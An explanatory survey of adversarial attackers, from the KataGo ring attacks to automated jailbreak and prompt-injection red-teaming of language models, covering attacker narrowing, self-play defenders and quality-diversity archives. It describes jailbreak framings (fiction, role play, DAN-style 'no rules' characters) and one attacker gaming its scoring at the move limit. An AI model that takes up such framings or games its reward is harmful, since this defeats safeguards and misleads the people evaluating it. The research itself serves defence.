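An attacker can be far weaker than its target overall and still beat it most of the time. The best-documented case is in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

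In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Yet a team member who was a novice at Go beat the attacker. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The results form a loop like those in the number games, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the attacker.

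### How the attacker wins

KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win. The program can then search ahead, and it plays better the more positions it examines. Without search, it plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman once it examines more than 128 positions per move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
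|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware when it searches ten million positions. More search does protect it, but the protection grows slowly. The researchers took five decisive positions from games that KataGo had lost and had it search a billion positions from each. It still chose a losing move every time.

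The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human beginner could save the ring, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but they couldn't read its weights. When the attacker searched ahead, it used this access to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo was frozen while the attacker trained. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 processor), which the researchers put at 14 percent of KataGo's own training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later revised the figure to 10 percent. The attacker played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and its network needed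 about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

An earlier attacker was trained with only 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won almost every game against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass when passing lost the game. This took hardly any skill. One older version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random and passed whenever that would win. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the earlier attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained the ring-building attacker against this patched version.

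### Learning from a losing start

The attacker's network began with random weights, so at first it lost almost every game. It still learned from its losses, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. These predictions can be checked no matter who wins. Prompt-injection attackers trained only on success or failure don't get this extra feedback.

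Wang and colleagues also trained the attacker in 28 stages, against increasingly strong targets. The first ten targets were older versions of KataGo without search, starting with one whose network was as small as the attacker's. The eleventh was the newest version, still without search. The remaining stages increased that version's search from 2 to 131,072 positions per move. The attacker moved to the next stage when it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

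The attacker made little progress against KataGo's full-strength settings for a few hundred GPU-days, then improved abruptly. At one point it could beat the newest version without search but won almost no games when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. A red team that stopped there could easily have concluded that search made KataGo safe.

Starting with a much better Go player didn't help. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that began as a copy of KataGo, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other attackers had made clear progress. This was only one run, and the attacker might have improved eventually. But the result makes sense if the copy inherited KataGo's misjudgement of rings, because it would then have had no reason to build a position it evaluated as lost.

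### Why self-play missed the weakness

The same misjudgement probably helped the weakness persist through millions of games of self-play, in which KataGo trains against itself. A player who builds a ring trap gives up most of the board and loses badly if the opponent saves the ring. One copy of KataGo might fail to save it, but the other copy wouldn't try to set the trap.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives a related explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the Go experiments. Self-play produces too few rings for the network to learn how they work, and what it learns from ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. There are also many kinds of ring, and any one attacker is likely to settle on one or two.

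In an earlier discussion, *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggested that KataGo's network had learned a shortcut for counting the empty points around a group that would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases. Wu suspected that the network's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, had made this shortcut more likely. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and found that it was also vulnerable to ring attacks. This rules out convolution as the cause but leaves the lack of examples as a plausible one.

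### Defences and new attackers

The transformer was one of three defences that Tseng and colleagues examined. The other two trained KataGo on examples of the attack. In each case, they then trained new attackers against the defended program:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
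| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All these attackers started from earlier attackers instead of random weights, and the compute figures include that earlier training. The last figure is high because the transformer had far less training than KataGo.

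Wu had introduced the practice positions in December 2022, when KataGo began playing a small share of its self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. Within months, the original attacker lost all 50 of its test games against a new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against that version with much more search. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained that most of the early improvement was in positions close to the final capture. An attacker could avoid these by making the capture inevitable many moves in advance.

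The same thing happened in 2024. Wu added positions from two newer attackers to KataGo's training, and their win rates fell from 65 to 3 percent and from 91 to 0 percent. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 GPU-days adapting an older attacker, which produced the 75 percent win rate in the table. Training on a known attack worked well against that attack but did little against the next variation. One of the two blocked attackers had also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

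For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. They then played every attacker against every defender, as coevolution researchers do to detect cycling. Both sides could still beat their opponents from earlier rounds, so they showed no sign of forgetting. But an attacker that had never played the first eight defenders learned to beat the ninth in 81 percent of games.

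The nine rounds gave the defender some protection. When the final defender examined 4,096 positions per move, that new attacker won only 4 percent of games, and a second new attacker won 5 percent. But the defender still wasn't safe at this setting, because the attacker that had trained through all nine rounds won 59 percent.

The defenders from rounds five, six and eight had also looked hard to beat, because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The ninth attacker later beat all three, so the earlier results had overstated how strong these defenders were. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier attackers got stuck refining the first strategy that worked a little.

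Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282, so the compute needed to find new attacks limited how many examples the defenders could learn from.

### Work since then

Tseng and colleagues tested no version of KataGo newer than May 2024, the month the project began releasing larger and stronger networks. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the current program has the same weakness. They mention a concurrent study in which a network combining convolution with a transformer handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

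Both Go teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such methods in a different two-player contest. The methods generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them. Population training may make attacks harder, but on this evidence it doesn't remove the weaknesses.

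### General skill and skill against one opponent

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both research teams, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would expect to beat anyone.

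In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports the game. Shin and Pelrine played different versions of KataGo, so their handicaps aren't directly comparable. Still, no plausible difference in general skill would let Pelrine give KataGo nine stones when Shin needed to receive two.

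General ability still affects the result. The attacker's win rate fell as KataGo searched further, and the attacker lost some games through its own weak play. In four of ten losses that a Go expert reviewed, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo escape. The attacker predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo weren't searching, and bad predictions may have caused some of these mistakes. Letting the attacker search more than 600 positions per move did not raise its win rate.

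The Go attacker gained its skill from a million games against one opponent, and its Go rank doesn't reflect that skill. In the 600 pairs of language models, the attackers had no training against their targets and relied mostly on general ability. This difference helps reconcile the two sets of results.

### What carries over to language models

In some ways, it should be easier to build a robust system for Go than for language. KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin, its opponent has a limited number of legal moves, and playing well never conflicts with resisting attack. A language model must handle almost any text while still helping legitimate users. If KataGo has weaknesses that a beginner-level player can exploit, a highly capable language model may well have them too.

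It is less certain that a weak attacker can find such weaknesses outside Go, because Go is unusually convenient for training one. The ring-building attacker queried KataGo's network tens of billions of times during training, by a rough calculation that assumes 100 moves per game and 300 queries per move. A red team that has to pay for each response from a large language model can't afford nearly that many. Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection attacker used at most 260 attempts per test case, though it started from a language model that could already write.

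Go attackers can also practise against the real target at reduced strength. In the fourth round of attack and defence, one attacker stalled at a 3 percent win rate, and more practice against an earlier version of the defender raised that only to 5 percent. Training went better when the researchers kept the current defender but cut its search from 64 positions per move to 4. Lowering GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort made it hardly any easier to attack, so language-model researchers may need separate models as intermediate targets.

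Scoring is more reliable in Go than in most red teaming, but attackers can still exploit it. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers learned to drag games out until they reached a move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished board. An attacker could get credit for a position it would have lost if play had continued. The researchers began counting games that hit the limit as losses, and the share of these games fell from 59 to 22 percent. It fell to zero after they made the penalty worse than an ordinary defeat. When a language model is the judge, there are more such loopholes, and red teams have a harder time spotting them.

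## Attackers that narrow during training with a defender

An attacker can keep succeeding but stop finding new weaknesses if it repeats the same kind of attack. The 2022 attacker that kept asking about invisibility did this against a frozen target. Training a defender alongside the attacker might prevent this, because once the defender learns to block the repeated attack, the attacker must find another to keep succeeding. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have conflicting results on whether it does.

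### Training both sides in turn

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains an attacker and a defender with GRPO. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. It then faces a defender built on Qwen2.5-7B, and the two take turns training, ten steps at a time. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and it earns a reward for answering those helpfully, so it can't maximize its reward by refusing everything.

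The judge scores each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance (a), harm (c) and detail (d), and the attacker's main reward is

a × (c + d) / 200.

The attacker therefore earns more when the target gives a partly useful reply than when it refuses. It also earns a smaller reward for writing a coherent, on-topic prompt, even if the target refuses.

Using a single message per request, an attacker with 14 billion parameters got GPT-4.1 to comply with 23 percent of harmful requests from the public AdvBench set before training and 79 percent after. In conversations of up to five turns, its success rate rose from 59 to 90 percent. Models that had only lost their tendency to refuse, like the attackers in the 600-pair study, had much lower success rates, from 2.5 to 52.5 percent.

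The defenders improved too. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on four public test sets:

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

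The larger attacker produced the more robust defender. When the attacker skipped its solo practice, the defender dominated from the start, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing new attacks. Attacks on WildJailbreak then succeeded 32 percent of the time on average, compared with 22 percent for the full method. However, the three runs without solo practice varied widely.

The defenders improved least on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may be because the attacker's prompts lacked variety. By the end of training, the attacker presented almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

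They tried two remedies, both of which act on the attacker's choice of individual words. An entropy bonus like PISmith's raised the average distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the success rate from 84 to 73 percent. The attacker used more settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but still wrapped every request in a fictional or professional scenario. A slightly larger bonus made its text incoherent. The other remedy, which adjusted each training update to keep entropy steady, changed neither the success rate nor the variety of attacks.

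PISmith's entropy bonus helped an attacker find its first successes, which is a different problem from narrowing. An attacker can raise its entropy by rewording the same attack, so the bonus gives it little reason to change strategy once it finds one that works. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this comparison against a fixed GPT-4.1, so the figures don't show how much a learning defender would have helped.

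### Measuring how alike the attacks become

Tava (2026) tried to reproduce the narrowing with a defender that did learn, in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker was updated twice and the defender once. The attacker's reward depended only on whether the attack succeeded.

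To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours after every update. A separate model converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. Texts with similar content have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same one. Attack diversity retention (ADR) after u updates is

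ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where d_b(u) is the average distance between pairs of attacks on behaviour b, and d_b(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, which gives an ADR of 0.60. Tava then drew a fresh set of attacks for a final check on each run:

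| Run | ADR | ADR for attacks of similar length | First-attempt success, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

The attacks became more alike as they became more successful. But ADR rose at first in two of the runs, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, so an early check would have suggested that variety was growing.

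The attacks nearly doubled in length in two runs, and longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings. Comparing only attacks of similar length made the decline smaller but didn't remove it. The attacker's strategies also changed, with requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals rising from 14 percent of successes in the first three updates to 63 percent in the last three.

However, ADR doesn't measure how many strategies an attacker uses. Runs 1 and 3 ended with the same ADR, but at the last update 79 percent of run 1's successes used this framing, while run 3's were divided among four kinds of attack. Tava also decided to end the runs after seeing that ADR had fallen clearly below 0.75, the level set in advance as evidence of narrowing. Stopping on that basis makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

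### Six possible causes

In a follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three versions of the training. One repeated the original setup, another froze the defender, and the last halved the attacker's learning rate while the defender kept learning. Each version had only one run, with 24 attacker updates, which Tava calls iterations:

| | Defender learns | Defender frozen | Half learning rate |
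|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |

The attacks probably didn't narrow mainly because the defender learned to block some kinds, since they narrowed sooner against a frozen defender. Their variety fell below 0.75 at iteration 10 when the defender was frozen and at iteration 16 when it was trained.

Even the delay is uncertain, because each version was run only once. Tava's three earlier runs, which also trained the defender, had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen and learning versions also differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, when their setups were still identical because the defender had not yet been updated.

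Some kinds of attack may work better than others from the start, which would draw any learner towards them. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same behaviour from the previous iteration. In all three versions, the new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had. This advantage could come from a weakness in the defender or from the preferences of the single judge Tava used.

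**Reward reinforcement.** The reward depends on success, not variety, so training may make the most successful kind of attack more common with each update. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. But Tava didn't measure whether an update made the successful attacks more likely. In those runs, the kinds of attack overrepresented among the successful ones did not reliably become more common in the next iteration.

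**Selection of training examples.** Each update used at most 512 attacks, chosen at random from the roughly 1,170 to 1,490 that carried a training signal. The chosen attacks were as varied as the rest, so the selection did not cause the narrowing.

**Update size.** The attacker can settle into a narrow set of attacks without very large updates, since the half-rate version had only small ones and still lost about 30 percent of its spread. But the frozen version had two very large updates at the beginning, which may have made it narrow sooner.

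Adjusting for length raised the final ADRs to 0.68 with a learning defender, 0.57 with a frozen one and 0.84 at half the learning rate, so longer attacks again explain part of the decline. Attacks on the same behaviour shared few three-word sequences even at the start, so a measure of that overlap hardly changed in any version, and a red team that checked only for repeated wording would have missed the narrowing.

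Tava considers the success edge and reward reinforcement, working together, the most likely causes, but can't separate their effects. If this is right, changing the defender or the learning rate mostly affects when the attacks narrow, and preventing the narrowing requires a different reward.

### Self-play that kept attacks varied

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and is rewarded if the defender gives harmful help or refuses something harmless. The defender is rewarded for the opposite. The model reasons privately in both roles.

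The researchers compared self-play with training only the attacker against a fixed defender. They took about 250 attacks from late in training for each version and had GPT-4o assign each one to one of 35 known tactics. The most common tactic accounted for 86 percent of attacks with a fixed defender and 30 percent with self-play.

They also calculated an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution of tactics. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would have an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for attacker-only training.

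Tava and Liu and colleagues agree that attacks narrow quickly when the defender is fixed. They differ on whether a learning defender prevents the narrowing or only delays it, and their experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Tava | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender | One model in both roles |
| Length of training | 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates | 200 steps, with both roles learning throughout |
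| Attacker's reward | Success only | Success, keeping the request's intent, and following a set format |
| What the diversity measure compares | Attacks on the same request | Attacks on different requests |
| Result late in training | The attacker wins about 60% of the time | The defender almost always avoids giving harmful help |

Liu and colleagues' attacker-only version had the same reward and number of training steps as self-play, so those factors can't by themselves explain why self-play kept attacks varied. Training length could still explain the disagreement with Tava, where the versions were far apart at iteration 12 but close together by iteration 24. Self-RedTeam's attacks might also have narrowed with more training.

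The diversity measures can give different results for the same attacker. An attacker that always used one tactic for fraud and another for malware would have a low ADR but look varied across requests. *CoFiBreak* (2026) adds that embedding distance also reflects what an attack asks for, so attacks on different subjects can look varied even if they use the same tactic. This should affect GPT-4o's tactic labels less. The choice of measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Tava's attacks also became more alike across different behaviours.

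The strength of the defender may be the most important difference. Each of Tava's defender updates took only about 12 optimisation steps, and the attacker kept winning, so training put little pressure on it to change its most common attack. Self-RedTeam's defender, by contrast, learned to stop most attacks. Self-play also trains the attacker's weights to defend, which could affect attack variety independently of the changing opponent. Running Self-RedTeam for longer and measuring its ADR would help settle the question.

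Tava's attacker was larger than its defender, so this narrowing, like the 2022 attacker's, doesn't depend on a capability gap.

### Why narrow attacks give narrow protection

Suppose an agent has ten weaknesses, and an attacker collects 1,000 successful attacks, 950 of which exploit the same one. The agent soon learns to resist those 950 in training, after which more attacks of the same kind don't improve it. The other nine weaknesses have only five or six examples each. The measured success rate can still fall by 95 percent if the attacker keeps using the attack that no longer works.

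*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The experiment comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against two small models on 560 prompt-injection tasks and saved every attack that worked. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks against Qwen3-4B and 1,783 against Llama 3.1 8B, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and 1,671.

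The researchers then trained each model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate correct behaviour. They tested the results on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks that the models had not seen in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
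|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four comparisons. But with 40 tasks, a difference of 2.5 percentage points is a single task, so only the first row shows a large difference, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The experiment compares collections from two different attackers, so it doesn't show that adding attacks to a collection makes an agent weaker. A safer conclusion is that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how much protection they give.

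To check whether the collections were repetitive, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked and grouped the descriptions into a dictionary of strategies. They then scored how well the dictionary explained attacks of a kind that neither tool had produced, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept discovering relevant strategies, its score would keep rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama 3.1 8B, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first 50 of 250 training steps.

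Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording rather than strategy. RL-Hammer's attacker satisfied one of these features by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text. PISmith reduces its entropy bonus once attacks start succeeding often, which is when repetition becomes a risk.

PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, adds a reward for new strategies:

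reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack).

A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker can't collect this reward by writing nonsense. The dictionary also keeps old strategies when it is updated, so returning to one earns almost nothing. PIPETTE's attacker reached coverage scores of about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two models. Attacks that adapted over about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10 percent of the 40 tasks against the three defended models tested this way. PIPETTE also changes how the defender trains, so the improvement may not come from varied attacks alone.

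Other evidence suggests that varied attacks help but aren't enough. Self-RedTeam's defender, built on Qwen2.5-14B, complied with 37 percent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 51 percent for a defender trained on a fixed set of prompts. Both complied with about 10 percent of the prompts in DAN. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison of defenders built on Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGRPO's defender did better than Self-RedTeam's on all four attack test sets, even though AdvGRPO's attacker used a narrow range of attacks.

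An attacker can be rewarded for variety and still succeed often. *CoFiBreak* rewards differences in both strategy and content, and its attacker broke 98.8 percent of AdvBench cases within ten attempts. It also found 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct successful strategies as the best competing method. But such rewards can destabilise training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a reward for variety made attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar tasks when Qwen3-8B was the target. With Gemma 3 12B as the target and different training settings, the same reward made the attacker's training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

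## Archives that store many different kinds of attack

Rewarding an attacker for both success and variety can leave it with too little of either one, because the two rewards conflict. A quality-diversity archive, which stores attacks instead of past opponents, reduces this conflict by comparing each attack only with others of the same kind.

### Filling the grid

Most of these archives use MAP-Elites, an algorithm from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It looks for the best solution in every cell of a grid whose dimensions the user chooses. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to attacks on language models. Their grid had ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play, which made 100 cells. After generating some starting attacks, their system repeated these steps:

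1. Choose a stored attack at random.
2. Choose another cell, favouring cells whose current attacks score badly.
3. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit that cell, changing first the risk category and then the style.
4. Discard the new attack if its wording is too close to the original's.
5. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current attack produced.
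6. Store the new attack if its response is more harmful or if the cell is empty.

An attack that works in one cell can be a starting point for attacks in others. One that gets help with fraud, for example, may need only small changes to get help with cybercrime. Samvelyan and colleagues found fewer successful attacks when they wrote every attack from scratch or rewrote attacks only within their own cells.

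After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the stored attacks worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98 percent worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are percentages of the archive's cells, not of all attempts. Each round processed at least 16 prompts, so the search generated more than 300 candidates per cell on average. The model that rewrote the attacks had 70 billion parameters, far more than these targets. The method also reached 90 percent against the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but none of these experiments tested a weak attacker.

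### Coverage and the quality-diversity score

Researchers usually summarise an archive with two numbers:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

quality-diversity score = sum of the scores of all stored attacks.

In this invented example, 0 is a refusal and 1 is a fully harmful response:

| | Role play | Slang | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.2 | empty |
| Cybercrime | 0.4 | empty | 0.1 |

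Four of the six cells are filled, so coverage is 67 percent, and the quality-diversity score is 1.6. Suppose the algorithm rewrites the best attack, fraud by role play, for three other cells. The version for cybercrime in slang scores 0.5 and fills an empty cell. The version for cybercrime by role play scores 0.7 and replaces the attack that scored 0.4. The version for fraud in slang scores 0.1, so the existing attack stays. Coverage is now 83 percent and the quality-diversity score is 2.4.

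Neither number measures how many attacks work. An archive of six attacks that each scored 0.4 would have full coverage and the same quality-diversity score of 2.4. If success requires a score above 0.5, that archive contains no successful attacks, while the one in the example contains two.

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares MAP-Elites with PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly refines its prompts. Against GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227, but 146 of the MAP-Elites cells held attacks that scored above 0.5, compared with 73 of PAIR's.

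### Larger archives and trained attackers

In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) kept every attack that scored above 0.6, instead of one per cell. Against Ministral 8B, their system collected 10,418 attacks, while Rainbow Teaming's grid could hold only 100. The two systems were about equal in variety, but this was measured using only the best attack in each cell, so it is unclear how much variety the other 10,000 or so attacks added.

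Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained models to write attacks instead of rewriting stored ones. They used four attackers built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. Each attacker practised a few styles, and every 400 training steps the system reassigned the styles according to which ones each attacker produced most. The reward for an attack was

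harm score × probability of the requested category × probability of the requested style.

An attacker therefore earned little for a harmful response of the wrong kind. The archive also supplied training examples, which kept rare kinds of attack in the training data. The table gives the quality-diversity score, out of a possible 154, followed by coverage:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
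|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| One attacker trained with GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is uneven. Rainbow Teaming started from ordinary benchmark prompts, which had a quality-diversity score of 6.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the trained attackers learned from a set whose score PAIR had already raised to 29.6. GFlowNets, a training method that favours varied outputs, learned from the same set, so it is the fairer comparison.

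GPT-2 is far less capable than any of these targets, so the attackers succeeded despite their low general ability. But they began by imitating attacks that partly worked, and an attacker facing a new and very robust model may have no such attacks to imitate.

### Groups instead of preset categories

A preset grid has no cell for a kind of attack that its designers didn't think of. Such an attack has to compete in whichever cell it is assigned to, where a more familiar attack may already score higher. Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both list the fixed categories as a limitation.

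*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaces the grid with groups that form during the search. Its algorithm puts similar prompts into the same group, called a species, and uses the groups to choose which attacks to rewrite. The paper compares two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other (entailment). It also compares forming groups around the highest-scoring prompt with forming them by linking neighbouring prompts into chains.

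Each version had ten runs of 2,000 attempts against Llama 3.1 8B:

| Similarity measure | Groups formed | Median number of groups | Median score of the best 50 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Around a leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | By chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment | Around a leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment | By chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | – | 0.60 |

The runs varied so much that the advantage of chains over leaders could be due to chance. The best attacks also became more alike over time in every version, so the groups didn't prevent narrowing.

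Sorting attacks into chains can group unrelated ones. If attack A resembles B and B resembles C, all three share a group, even if A and C have nothing in common. When Shelar and Desell sorted 3,139 stored prompts into chains, 81 percent of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their group when similarity was measured by entailment, compared with 2 percent when it was measured by embeddings. Researchers who replace the grid therefore still decide in advance what counts as a different kind of attack when they choose a similarity measure.

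### Ranking failures against a strong target

Stepping stones are useful only if the algorithm can tell which attacks are worth keeping. If the judge gives only a pass or a fail, and every attack fails, all the stored attacks have the same score. The archive can still fill up, because any attack can fill an empty cell, but no later failure scores better than the one already there. Coverage could reach 100 percent even if the algorithm only rewrote random failures.

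Samvelyan and colleagues used nearly pass-or-fail scores in a version of their method that searched for trivia questions the target would get wrong. A successful question scored 1. A failed question entered the archive only if its cell was empty. It then scored 0.1 and stayed until a successful question replaced it. This worked because successes were common, and the average score reached 0.91.

Graded scores let the archive keep partial successes. The judge in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) gives 0 for a refusal, 0.1 for a reply that is neither relevant nor harmful, 0.3 for a relevant but harmless reply, 0.7 for a harmful but off-target reply, and 1 for a reply that is both harmful and relevant. An attack that gets a relevant, harmless reply can therefore replace one that gets a refusal.

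RainbowPlus gives attacks graded scores but discards every new one that scores 0.6 or less, so it can't build on partial successes. This may have hurt it against robust targets. It succeeded on an average of 81.1 percent of HarmBench requests across 12 models, but on only 29.0 percent with GPT-4o Mini and 6.0 percent with GPT-4.1 Nano. Asking GPT-4.1 Nano directly for the harmful material worked 3.3 percent of the time, and AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival method whose attacker had been through a warm-up phase, reached 20.5 percent. Dang and colleagues, who built RainbowPlus, attribute its low score to the lack of a warm-up phase.

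Rainbow Teaming compares two responses at a time, so it can also rank failed attacks, much like the comparisons that gave prompt-injection attackers partial credit. But its judge treats a response as less harmful if it explains why the request is unethical or suggests an alternative. Against a target that refuses everything, the search could therefore favour attacks that get curt refusals, even if those attacks are no closer to succeeding.

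Even graded scores don't help if every attack gets the same grade. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, evolved combinations of attack strategies instead of the text itself. The search ran for 30 generations of 30 attacks and filled 36 of the 216 cells in its grid. The best attacks scored 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy's best score was 0.4, the value for an ambiguous reply. Mitra writes that this "starves MAP-Elites of gradient signal". The archive and the target had disengaged, as the bit strings did when every host scored 0.

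Mitra's judge may have caused part of this problem. It looked for phrases typical of refusals, so it gave all ambiguous replies the same score, even if some contained more useful information than others. It also misclassified about 12 percent of the responses in a small manual check.

*Manifold of Failure* reports a similar failure on GPT-5-Mini, where neither MAP-Elites nor any competing method produced an attack that scored above 0.5, even with 15,000 queries. The grid had 625 cells, so each cell got an average of only 24 queries. Spreading attempts so widely is a disadvantage when only a few cells contain a weakness.

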